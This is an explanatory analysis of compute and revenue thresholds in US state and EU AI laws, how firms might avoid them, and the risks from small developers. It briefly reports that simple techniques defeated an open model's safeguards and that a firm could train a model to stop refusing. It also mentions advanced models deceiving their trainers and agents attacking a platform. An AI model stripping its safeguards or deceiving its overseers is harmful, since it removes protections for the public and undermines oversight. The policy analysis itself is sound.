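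In 2018, Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 it relaxed many of those rules.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank tested the new arrangement. The bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

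In an April 2023 review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and too slow to act on the ones they saw. It argued that the lighter rules and a less assertive approach to supervision had made the problem worse. It estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank's liquid assets would have been about 9% below the required level in December 2022 and 17% below in February 2023.

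Randal Quarles, who had been in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve when it relaxed the rules, denied that the changes had contributed to the failure. Michelle Bowman, a member of its board, also rejected the emphasis on the rules and objected that the review was the work of one board member. Critics could also point out that the official recession tests of the time assumed falling interest rates, so a bank endangered by rising rates might well have passed.

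The old liquidity rule would probably have forced the bank to hold more cash or triggered a warning months earlier. But the bank already had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, and it isn't clear that another would have changed much. The evidence that the higher threshold weakened oversight is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the collapse.

Size thresholds can also take effect too late, and this problem is less open to dispute. The Federal Reserve classified banks by their average assets over four quarters and then gave them time to adjust. Silicon Valley Bank's parent passed $100 billion on this measure in early 2021, but its first official stress test under the new rules was not due until 2024, and the bank failed before then.

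This lag is the part of the banking record that applies most clearly to AI. The bank tripled in size in two years, and Anthropic has grown even faster. The revenue tests in the state laws and the federal bill also rely on past revenue. Averages and transition periods protect a company from sudden changes in its duties, but they give the most leeway to the fastest-growing companies, whose safety procedures are also the most likely to lag behind their growth.

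Banking differs from AI in two other ways. A bank's assets are a reasonable proxy for the damage its failure can do, because larger banks owe more money to more people, but a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. Bank supervisors also have routine access to a bank's books, even below the higher thresholds, and they knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems. A state regulator would know much less about a frontier developer below the revenue threshold.

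### Mergers that regulators stopped seeing

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, US companies must notify the government before completing a merger above a certain size, and then wait while officials decide whether to investigate. Congress raised the main threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. This only freed companies from having to report deals between those two figures in advance. Mergers that harm competition remained illegal at any size.

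*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the exemption took effect. It also separated mergers between competitors, which can raise prices, from mergers between companies in different lines of business, which rarely do. A change caused by the economy should have appeared among the larger deals too.

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among those deals, with no similar rise among larger deals. Companies had apparently avoided some mergers because they expected officials to review them, and went ahead once they no longer had to give notice. Each deal was small, but together they could leave a local market with very few competitors.

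Looking for bunching would have missed most of this effect, because many of the deals were naturally below $50 million and the companies didn't need to shrink anything to escape notice. A threshold can therefore change the behaviour of firms that are far below it and made no effort to avoid it. Similarly, an AI developer whose model needed only 3 × 10^25 operations would have no reason to adjust its training run to escape the state laws, but it might test the model less carefully because nobody would ask for the results.

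The merger evidence is particularly relevant to duties to notify and report, which make up much of current AI law. General laws on negligence, fraud and discrimination still apply to a developer below every threshold, just as competition law still applied to a $40 million merger. But officials seldom enforce a law against conduct they don't know about. Exempting a developer from reporting can therefore exempt it in practice from the underlying law, even if the legislature only meant to reduce paperwork.

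The comparison is weaker in two respects. Wollmann could count the exempt mergers because commercial databases record deals whether or not the companies report them to the government. No equivalent list covers models that a company trains and uses privately, so a researcher might never find out which models fell below an AI threshold. A single model below the threshold could also contribute to an irreversible catastrophe, whereas one small merger rarely does much damage and officials can sometimes undo it years later.

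## Incentives to stay below an AI threshold, and the rules against it

Firms in other fields have held back their growth, rearranged their finances or misreported their size to stay below a threshold. An AI company has a reason to do the same only when:

cost of the duty > cost of staying below the threshold

Complying with the duty takes staff time, advisers and audits. It also brings burdens that paperwork estimates leave out, such as having to tell the public how the company looks for dangers in its models. To stay below the threshold, a company has to give something up, which might be a larger model, extra sales or another employee. A company prepared to lie about its numbers gives up none of these. It weighs the burden of complying against the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

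### A frontier developer and a small employer

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates what a frontier developer would have spent to comply with a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required quarterly reports on advanced models. It divides the department's figure of 5,000 hours a year among the 15 companies the rule might have covered, which gives 333 hours each, or about $33,500 at $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers. One executive who thought the department's figure was far too low put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

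Even $815,500 is tiny compared with what a leading developer would give up. If its best plan is a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of Grok 4's, it would have to cut that compute by 80% to stay outside the state laws, and hold every later model to the same limit. Holding down revenue also makes little sense. If the company keeps half of each extra dollar, as in the earlier example, staying at $500 million is worthwhile only if it would otherwise have exceeded that figure by less than about $1.6 million.

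A developer whose best plan is a training run only slightly above 10^26 operations would lose little by trimming it. But a start-up would also gain little, because its duties are light while its revenue is below $500 million. A large firm from another industry would gain the most, though legislators were probably more worried about other developers. For example, the manufacturer with $50 billion in sales described earlier could escape the full set of duties by trimming one modest run.

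For a small employer, the best figures come from California's 2024 draft rules on privacy and automated decisions. Officials estimated that a business would spend $6,768 on its first risk assessment and $21,874 to $32,810 on adapting its automated decision-making, then 15–30% of those amounts in each later year. That averages roughly $9,000 to $17,000 a year over five years. Under a law that exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from all these costs, a 49-person firm whose next employee would add $8,000 a year to its profits would do better not to hire, though it could also avoid the costs by no longer using the software. Colorado's 2024 exemption would have spared small firms only part of such costs.

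The two answers differ because a small employer can cross its threshold with a single hire, while a frontier developer usually crosses in steps worth millions of dollars. This holds even though the cost estimates are uncertain. Rinehart calculates that using an outside consultant could raise the cost of the risk assessment from $6,768 to $17,760. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts a small business's initial cost at $6,058 under the final rules, which are narrower than the draft.

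Small developers can face larger bills. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%.

If compliance costs $815,500 and a company willing to break the law risks a single California penalty of $1 million, concealment has a lower expected cost than compliance unless the chance of detection is above 82%. But the $1 million cap applies to each violation, and a developer that ignores the law will fail to produce several required documents a year. With six violations at the maximum penalty, the break-even chance of detection falls to 14%.

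New York has taken steps that should make detection more likely. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so rivals and journalists can see who is missing from it.

### What a company could shift, and the legal answers

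| Measure | What a company could understate or shift | Legal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Work that contributed to the model but falls outside the count | Cumulative counting; itemised records |
| Revenue | Sales by a related company, or sales near the end of a year | Affiliate rules; longer look-back periods |
| Research budget | Spending by a related company or under another label | Affiliate rules; definitions that ignore accounting labels |
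| Group structure | One business divided among several companies | Affiliate rules; court doctrines on related companies |
| Employees | Staff of related firms; a count taken on a favourable day | Counts over many weeks; treating related firms as one employer |
| Users | People without accounts, or who arrive through another product | A regulator's power to use its own estimate |

California and New York both define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. Under both acts, a subsidiary must count its parent's revenue, but neither act expressly requires affiliates to combine their training compute as well.

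New York's act partly fills this gap. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a "person" to include a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that agreed to train one model in stages could therefore count as one developer, even if neither used 10^26 operations alone. SB 53 does not define "person". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats the two laws as identical in scope, apart from New York's territorial limit and its exemption for university research, but this difference in definitions could also matter. Neither law clearly covers companies that work on a model in turn without an agreement.

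Neither act defines "control". US banking law does, and it generally treats owning 25% of a company's voting shares as control. An investor with 30% of an AI laboratory's voting shares would meet that test, but might not count as its affiliate under the AI laws.

Where a statute is silent, courts have tools of their own. Ball and Ramakrishnan list four areas of law that deal with companies that divide themselves to escape a rule:

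- *Veil piercing* lets a court ignore a company's separate legal identity and hold its owners responsible.
- *Substantive consolidation* lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- The *integrated enterprise test* in labour law treats firms as one employer if they share such things as ownership, management and operations.
- *Common control tests* in banking regulation add together companies that answer to the same owner.

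They expect these techniques to work even better on AI developers, because few companies are at the frontier and an attempt to split one up would be obvious. That seems right for the best-known laboratories. But courts use the first two doctrines sparingly, as the cases in the paper's notes illustrate. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man divided a taxi business among ten companies with two cabs each, and New York's highest court found that the complaint did not justify holding him personally liable. In *Owens Corning* (2005), a federal appeals court refused to consolidate the company with its subsidiaries.

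The labour case is closer to AI thresholds. In 1965, the US Supreme Court treated a group of commonly owned radio stations as one employer, which put them over a federal agency's revenue threshold. If a legislature writes an affiliate rule, the regulator does not have to win that argument in each case.

### Later training and earlier revenue

Both state laws count a developer's later changes to a model together with the original training run. Without this rule, a developer could divide the training into stages, each below 10^26 operations, and treat them as separate.

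The wording about timing also makes the threshold harder to avoid. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run in which it "intends to use" enough compute, so it can't wait to comply until the run passes 10^26 operations. And because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, the status doesn't expire, even if the company keeps its next model small.

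Cumulative counting does less to address distillation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) contrasts SB 53's cumulative count with the distillation clause that New York has since dropped. Neither state's text now mentions teacher models or generating synthetic data, so developers have to decide for themselves whether to count the compute used for either.

Look-back periods make measures that go up and down harder to manipulate. If a measure is tested on a single day, companies can change it temporarily, as some apparently did by releasing bad news before the date of their share-price test. The state AI laws use revenue for a full calendar year, so a company that moves sales from December to January can delay the higher tier by a year but also raises its total for the next year. The federal bill's 36-month window, recalculated every month, would make such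 shifts almost pointless, but it would also delay the recognition of growth.

Legislators can also reduce what a company gains by staying below a threshold. California's rules on cybersecurity audits set a deadline of April 2028 for businesses with more than $100 million in revenue, 2029 for those with $50 million to $100 million, and 2030 for smaller ones, according to the National Law Review. Staying just under $100 million delays the deadline by only a year, which gives a business little reason to turn away customers.

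### Which operations to count

A company may not need to restructure at all if the counting rules let it leave out much of its work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, identify several rules that they think invite this:

- counting only the final model's own training, and leaving out the teacher from which it learned
- leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a project
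- letting the method of calculation vary with the context

One example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek made partly by distilling its stronger R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 excludes the compute used to train R1.

Casper and colleagues would instead count everything the developer spends on computing for the project. Developers could leave out the cost of resources that others had made openly available and of activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers. A regulator might still count an open model if the same developer had released it within about the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, resume work on it and restart the count from zero.

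These rules give different totals for the 30-billion-parameter student model from the section on compute, depending on where its teacher came from. The total would be 1.4 × 10^26 operations, above the state threshold, if the developer had trained the teacher itself, but 2.2 × 10^25 if another company had released the teacher openly. Under the European Commission's final guidelines, the lower figure applies in both cases.

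If all compute counts, however, a developer's smallest student model would inherit its largest teacher's compute, even if the student could do little more than summarise emails. New York's original bill addressed this by covering a student model only if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation. The exclusion for safety work is also hard to apply, because training that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exclusion and estimate in an itemised report that officials could audit.

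They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to cover a model. A developer can trade one for the other, because data written by people are expensive but need almost no computing, while machine-generated data are cheap but need a lot. SB 1047 instead required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either one. The higher tier in the state laws likewise requires a developer to exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Lawmakers chose this rule to protect small companies, and an "either" rule would remove much of that protection as computing gets cheaper.

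Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that better accounting is worth the trouble. They expect regulators who suspect gaming to audit how laboratories train their models, which would be expensive for both sides without a matching gain in safety. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues for repairing the thresholds because they still make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. The disagreement depends partly on how much regulators would learn from the audits besides the compute total. For example, an itemised record of a training run could show which safety tests the developer ran.

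### Efficient training and other welcome responses

Some ways of staying below a threshold are good for everyone. A developer that finds a way to train the same model with half the compute saves money and electricity, and would probably have adopted the method without any law. A developer that chooses to build a less capable model may reduce the risk. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation.

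Their subject is *avoision*, a term from earlier legal scholarship for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of their examples, after the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but were not covered by the rules.

Efficient training can also keep a dangerous model below a compute threshold. If a developer reaches a dangerous capability with 5 × 10^25 operations, the harm is the same whether or not it meant to avoid the threshold. Punishing efficiency would be a mistake, and a compute count can't show why a developer made its training more efficient. The sensible response is to treat the model as a case the threshold has missed. A law can still penalise false compute figures without discouraging better methods, because a false figure changes only the record.

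Fairness laws raise a similar question about human involvement. An employer might have a manager consider each application properly and use the software's score as one piece of evidence, as many legislators hope, or have the manager approve every recommendation in a few seconds. Yew and colleagues warn that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so adding a person may not make the decision any fairer.

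### The incentive not to look

A law could avoid compute counts by applying only when tests show that a model is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to investigate whether their models are dangerous. They consider this especially harmful because the public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these systems.

Suppose a test costs $200,000 and the result is worth $400,000 to the developer, which could use it to fix the model and reassure customers. Without the law, the developer runs the test. Now suppose the law imposes duties costing $1 million if the result is bad. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a bad result, the expected cost is $300,000 and it still runs the test. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the expected cost is $500,000 and it doesn't. The law therefore discourages testing more strongly the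 more the developer suspects that its model is dangerous.

Lawmakers can break this link by requiring the test before anyone knows the result, for example from every developer above a compute threshold. The developer could still make little effort to find what the model can do, or choose easy tests, which Yew and colleagues call "benchmark shopping". They recommend independent assessments and common standards for tests. Fear of lawsuits or a public disaster also gives developers a reason to find out what their models can do, though a weaker one if they expect nobody to trace the harm to their model.

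The state laws don't use capability as their trigger, but they contain weaker versions of the same incentive. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company can report less by assessing less. A company can also be fined for not following its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't delay New York's deadline by putting off a conclusion, but it can still avoid triggering the deadline by collecting too little information to reach one.

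Employees may know facts that their company has chosen not to examine. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. An engineer who knows only that the compute total is wrong may fall outside that group and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### What companies have done so far

Almost everything written about avoiding AI thresholds is prediction. In a June 2025 study, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the EU AI Act and relied mostly on examples from other fields. Companies do sell schools products described as general-purpose, and they suggest this may be a way to avoid the act's stricter rules for systems built specifically for education. These sales could also be ordinary business, since companies often sell one product to many kinds of customer.

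Other apparent examples don't show avoidance either. DeepSeek's $6 million figure shows how counting only some costs can mislead, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek chose it to escape a law. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning could then improve models with little compute, which is enough to explain the decrease.

The best-documented response to a threshold is political pressure to raise it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold to address opposition. This openly and lawfully put a company with $300 million in revenue below the threshold, when it would otherwise have had to shrink or restructure to get there.

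The lack of other evidence is not very reassuring, because the laws are so new and outsiders can rarely check a developer's compute total.

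## Small developers whose models could cause severe harm

A developer whose most dangerous model is already below the threshold doesn't need to restructure or falsify anything to keep that model outside the law. Newsom (2024) made this a central objection to California's bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

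A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It covers only foundation models, which have to be general-purpose, so it leaves out specialised models that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered if they were above its compute and cost thresholds.

Spelled out, the argument against size thresholds is:

1. Causing severe harm takes a certain level of capability.
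2. The compute and money needed to reach that level fall over time.
3. A fixed size threshold doesn't fall with them.
4. Developers below the threshold will therefore eventually build models that could cause severe harm.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today. Mertens and colleagues measured gains from methods shared across the field that work out to roughly a threefold reduction in required compute each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall to 10^26 operations in about eight months, 10^25 in less than three years and 10^24 in about five. With a legal threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26, models with this ability would fall below the threshold about two years later.

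### What severe harm requires

The best recent evidence comes from hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated *exploits* from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had strong capabilities of the same kind. GLM-5.3 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its parameters. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

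Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but independent work is consistent with their findings. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. The weaknesses they exploit aren't new. The tools make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the NCSC says they give a typical attacker no new capability.

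Some harm therefore depends more on a model's price than on how advanced it is, so cheap models can matter earlier than the argument suggests. But the NCSC was describing break-ins that good security would have stopped, which are far less severe than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that the state laws are meant to address.

The capability needed for a disaster can also rise. Once organisations fix the flaws that one model can find, attackers need a better model. In biology, an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as advice. Whether a cheap model can cause a catastrophe depends on both how quickly the price of capability falls and how quickly defences improve.

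### How quickly other developers catch up

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

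Other estimates vary with the tests:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. For open models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier.
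- *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The last result suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing, since AISI's figure has fallen but Edwards and Emberson found a lag of four months, slightly longer than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three. Still, all of these lags are under a year, and legislatures rarely amend a statute that fast.

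These models need surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI gives a score of 147 on its index to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and 148 to Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released six and a half months later, in January 2026. It estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eighty-sixth as many. The comparison is rough, because the compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and both scores have wide margins of error. But several other leading open models of 2025, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Z.ai, also took between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. These models and Kimi K2.5 are all below both the EU and American thresholds. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for the GLM-5 models it lists, so GLM-5.3 might be above one of those thresholds.

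This is strong evidence that models below the compute thresholds can come close to the frontier. It is weaker evidence that small companies can build such models, because Alibaba is one of the largest firms in China, and Moonshot and Z.ai are well funded. At the prices used earlier, the computing for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $1.8 million at the end of 2026, but that excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

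A small company is more likely to get a dangerous capability by adapting an open model than by training a model from scratch. It may not need a data centre, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

### Specialised biological models

Newsom's other adjective, "specialized", applies best to biology. Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new proteins. The fear is that someone could use one to make a virus more harmful.

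President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report to the government on these models if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the current state laws has a similar provision.

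Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, shows the difference this makes. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is 22 times the order's biological threshold but about 2% of the state threshold. The developers trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. But the weights are public, so someone else could try to train it on those genomes, which would probably take far less compute than the original training.

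Lowering the states' compute threshold to 10^23 operations would probably not bring Evo 2 under the state laws, because they apply only to general-purpose foundation models. The developer of a model that produces only genetic sequences would have a good argument that it falls outside that definition, even if training it took 10^27 operations.

The danger of these models is much less certain than their small size. Turning a design into a working organism takes skilled laboratory work, and most designs fail. The open-model lags described above come from general and hacking tests, so they don't help in judging this danger. Compute is also a poor guide within the field. AlphaFold 2, which changed how biologists study proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, below even the order's threshold.

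### Four developers under the current laws

The table shows how the laws and the main federal bill would apply to four hypothetical developers. All four make their models available in New York, California and the EU.

| Developer | Training compute | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory with $100 million a year in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years | 1.5 × 10^26 | Short model reports and incident reports; no safety framework and no fines | All systemic-risk duties | Safety framework and annual audit |
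| Ten-person firm that distils a leading model into an open one | 2 × 10^22, added to the open model's 1.8 × 10^24 | None | None | None |
| University group with a model of genetic sequences | 2 × 10^24 | None | Probably none | None |
| Foreign company that releases a general-purpose model's weights under an open-source licence | 6 × 10^24 | None | Copyright policy and summary of training data | None |

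Only one of the four, the low-revenue laboratory, has safety duties anywhere. The EU's rules are the strictest for it because they apply regardless of its revenue.

The ten-person firm starts with an open model that has 30 billion parameters and trains it on 10 billion tokens of text generated by a leading developer's much larger model. At $10 per million tokens, the text costs $100,000. Generating that text accounts for nearly all of the 2 × 10^22 operations involved. Even if all of them count, the total is less than a twentieth of the amount that would make the firm a provider under the EU's one-third rule. New York's dropped test for distilled models wouldn't have covered the firm either, because it started at $5 million. No regulator will be told if the firm has also trained the model to stop refusing requests.

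The university group is outside the American laws because its model is small and specialised. In Europe, a model that generates only genetic sequences is probably not general-purpose, and the EU AI Act separately excludes models developed solely for scientific research. New York's exception for universities would matter only if the group trained a much larger general model. It covers accredited institutions in New York State to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, so it wouldn't protect a company that the researchers founded to sell the model, or a university in another state whose model operates in New York. The exception doesn't depend on how dangerous the research is or whether the group publishes the model's weights.

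The European Commission could impose duties on the foreign company by designating its model. New York's RAISE Act would cover the company only if it had a larger model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and letting others copy a model counts as deploying it, so the act formally covers overseas developers of models that large. But a developer faces fines only if its revenue is above $500 million, and a court judgment may have little effect on a company with no assets in the United States.

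Federal policy has a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models doesn't yet cover open ones.

### Warning time from the leading developers

Defenders of size thresholds reply that the largest developers reach dangerous capabilities first, so a law that covers them gives everyone else notice of what smaller developers will be able to do later. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes this approach. It deliberately covers only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", those that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI argues that the most important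 risks are concentrated among these developers, and that models can become dangerous inside a company before the public has access to them.

Evidence on hacking supports the claim about which developers reach dangerous capabilities first. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI also describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

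But no law required Anthropic to do this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't specify when a large developer must hold a model back or whom it must warn.

Warnings under the state laws may also come slowly. A large developer that finishes an assessment of internal use just after sending a quarterly summary can wait almost three months to report it. If open models trail by four months, that leaves about a month before they catch up. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, which would add some time. But New York's law keeps the summaries out of public records and lets the state office share them only with other government bodies. The people who maintain vulnerable software might therefore not hear of the danger until the developer releases the model.

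How much a few months help depends on the threat. A software company can often fix a flaw in days or weeks, although the Firefox test shows that publishing a fix can help attackers. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

The reply is weakest for specialised biology, because the leading developers there may be small. The genetic model Evo 2, for example, came from a non-profit. Regulators who closely supervised OpenAI or Google would learn what information about viruses those companies' chatbots can provide, but they might learn little about what a genetic model can design.

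### Tort and criminal law below the threshold

Small developers are still subject to general law. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already imposes a duty of reasonable care. The RAISE Act leaves such duties in place, so a firm with no obligations under the act could still be liable for carelessly releasing a dangerous model. Making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer is also a crime, regardless of which model the offender used.

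Tort law works poorly when the harm is much larger than the company. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million, so precautions that removed the risk would be worth up to that amount. A company with $100 billion in assets has a reason to spend it. A start-up with $5 million can lose only $5 million, which makes its expected liability at most $5,000:

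0.001 × $5 million = $5,000

The start-up's owners would therefore save money by skipping a $50,000 safety test, even though the test would be worth much more than that to society. Claimants would also have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, which may be hard if the attacker ran a private copy and left no records.

Criminal law mainly deters attackers, because a developer that published a model's weights without wanting anyone hurt would usually lack the intent that serious offences require. But attackers who expect to die, or who live in a country that won't extradite them, have little to fear from it.

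These laws also apply mostly after harm has occurred, since nobody has to tell officials about the danger beforehand. General law is a reasonable substitute for an AI statute when the harm is moderate and the developer can pay for it, but catastrophic harm from a small developer meets neither condition.

### Pathogen rules without a size floor

US controls on dangerous pathogens apply to laboratories of any size, from a three-person university group to a large drug company. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, any laboratory that possesses, uses or transfers a listed germ or toxin, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, generally has to register with the government. Staff who handle these agents need an FBI security check, and government inspectors visit the laboratory. Possessing a listed agent without registering can be a crime.

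The programme's numerical thresholds measure the hazard. A researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin without registering, whatever the size of the employer. Other exemptions depend on the activity. For example, a hospital laboratory that identifies a listed germ in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the germ or passes it to a registered laboratory.

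The rules on possessing dangerous pathogens show that a legislature can regulate small organisations strictly when the danger justifies it. Copying the scheme for AI would be difficult, though. Officials can list pathogens by name because scientists broadly know which ones are dangerous, while a list of dangerous models would need reliable tests of capability. Pathogens are also physical and kept in a limited number of freezers, whereas thousands of people may download an open model on its first day, and a possession rule would require each of them to register.

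A narrower version might work for biology. A law could require anyone who trains a model on the genetic sequences of listed agents to register, regardless of compute, revenue or staff. The list already exists, and developers know what data they use. This would cover the university group if it used such data, but it would also cover harmless vaccine research. Since many of the sequences are public, it couldn't stop someone determined to train a model in secret.

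### After dangerous capabilities have spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their proposal, which covers only companies with very large research budgets, may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They can imagine a second set of rules for companies behind the frontier if only a manageable number of them build the risky systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close cooperation between governments.

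Ball and Ramakrishnan still want special rules for the largest developers even if small developers' models could cause severe harm. The most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, such as deceiving the people who train them, and somebody would have to investigate those risks. That is a good reason to keep the rules for leading developers, but it doesn't solve the problem of a ten-person firm with a dangerous model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that it does.

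They instead recommend massive investment in *resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack whoever built the model behind it. Much of the work needed against current hacking is routine. The NCSC says that organisations could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen by following good security practice, and that today's AI attacks are easy to detect because they generate so much noticeable activity. In biology, companies that manufacture DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences without knowing which model, if any, designed them.

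Resilience also protects against models from foreign developers and copies that nobody can recall. AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Preparation by potential victims is one of the few measures still available after that.

Open models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web, the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. David Chismon of the NCSC also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defences aren't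 yet reliable enough.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained emergency security teams. Lambert sees the extra people and money going into fixes as a sign that the system is working. That is plausible for software, where each fix protects many users, but it depends on organisations installing the fixes, and those that fall behind often have the least money.

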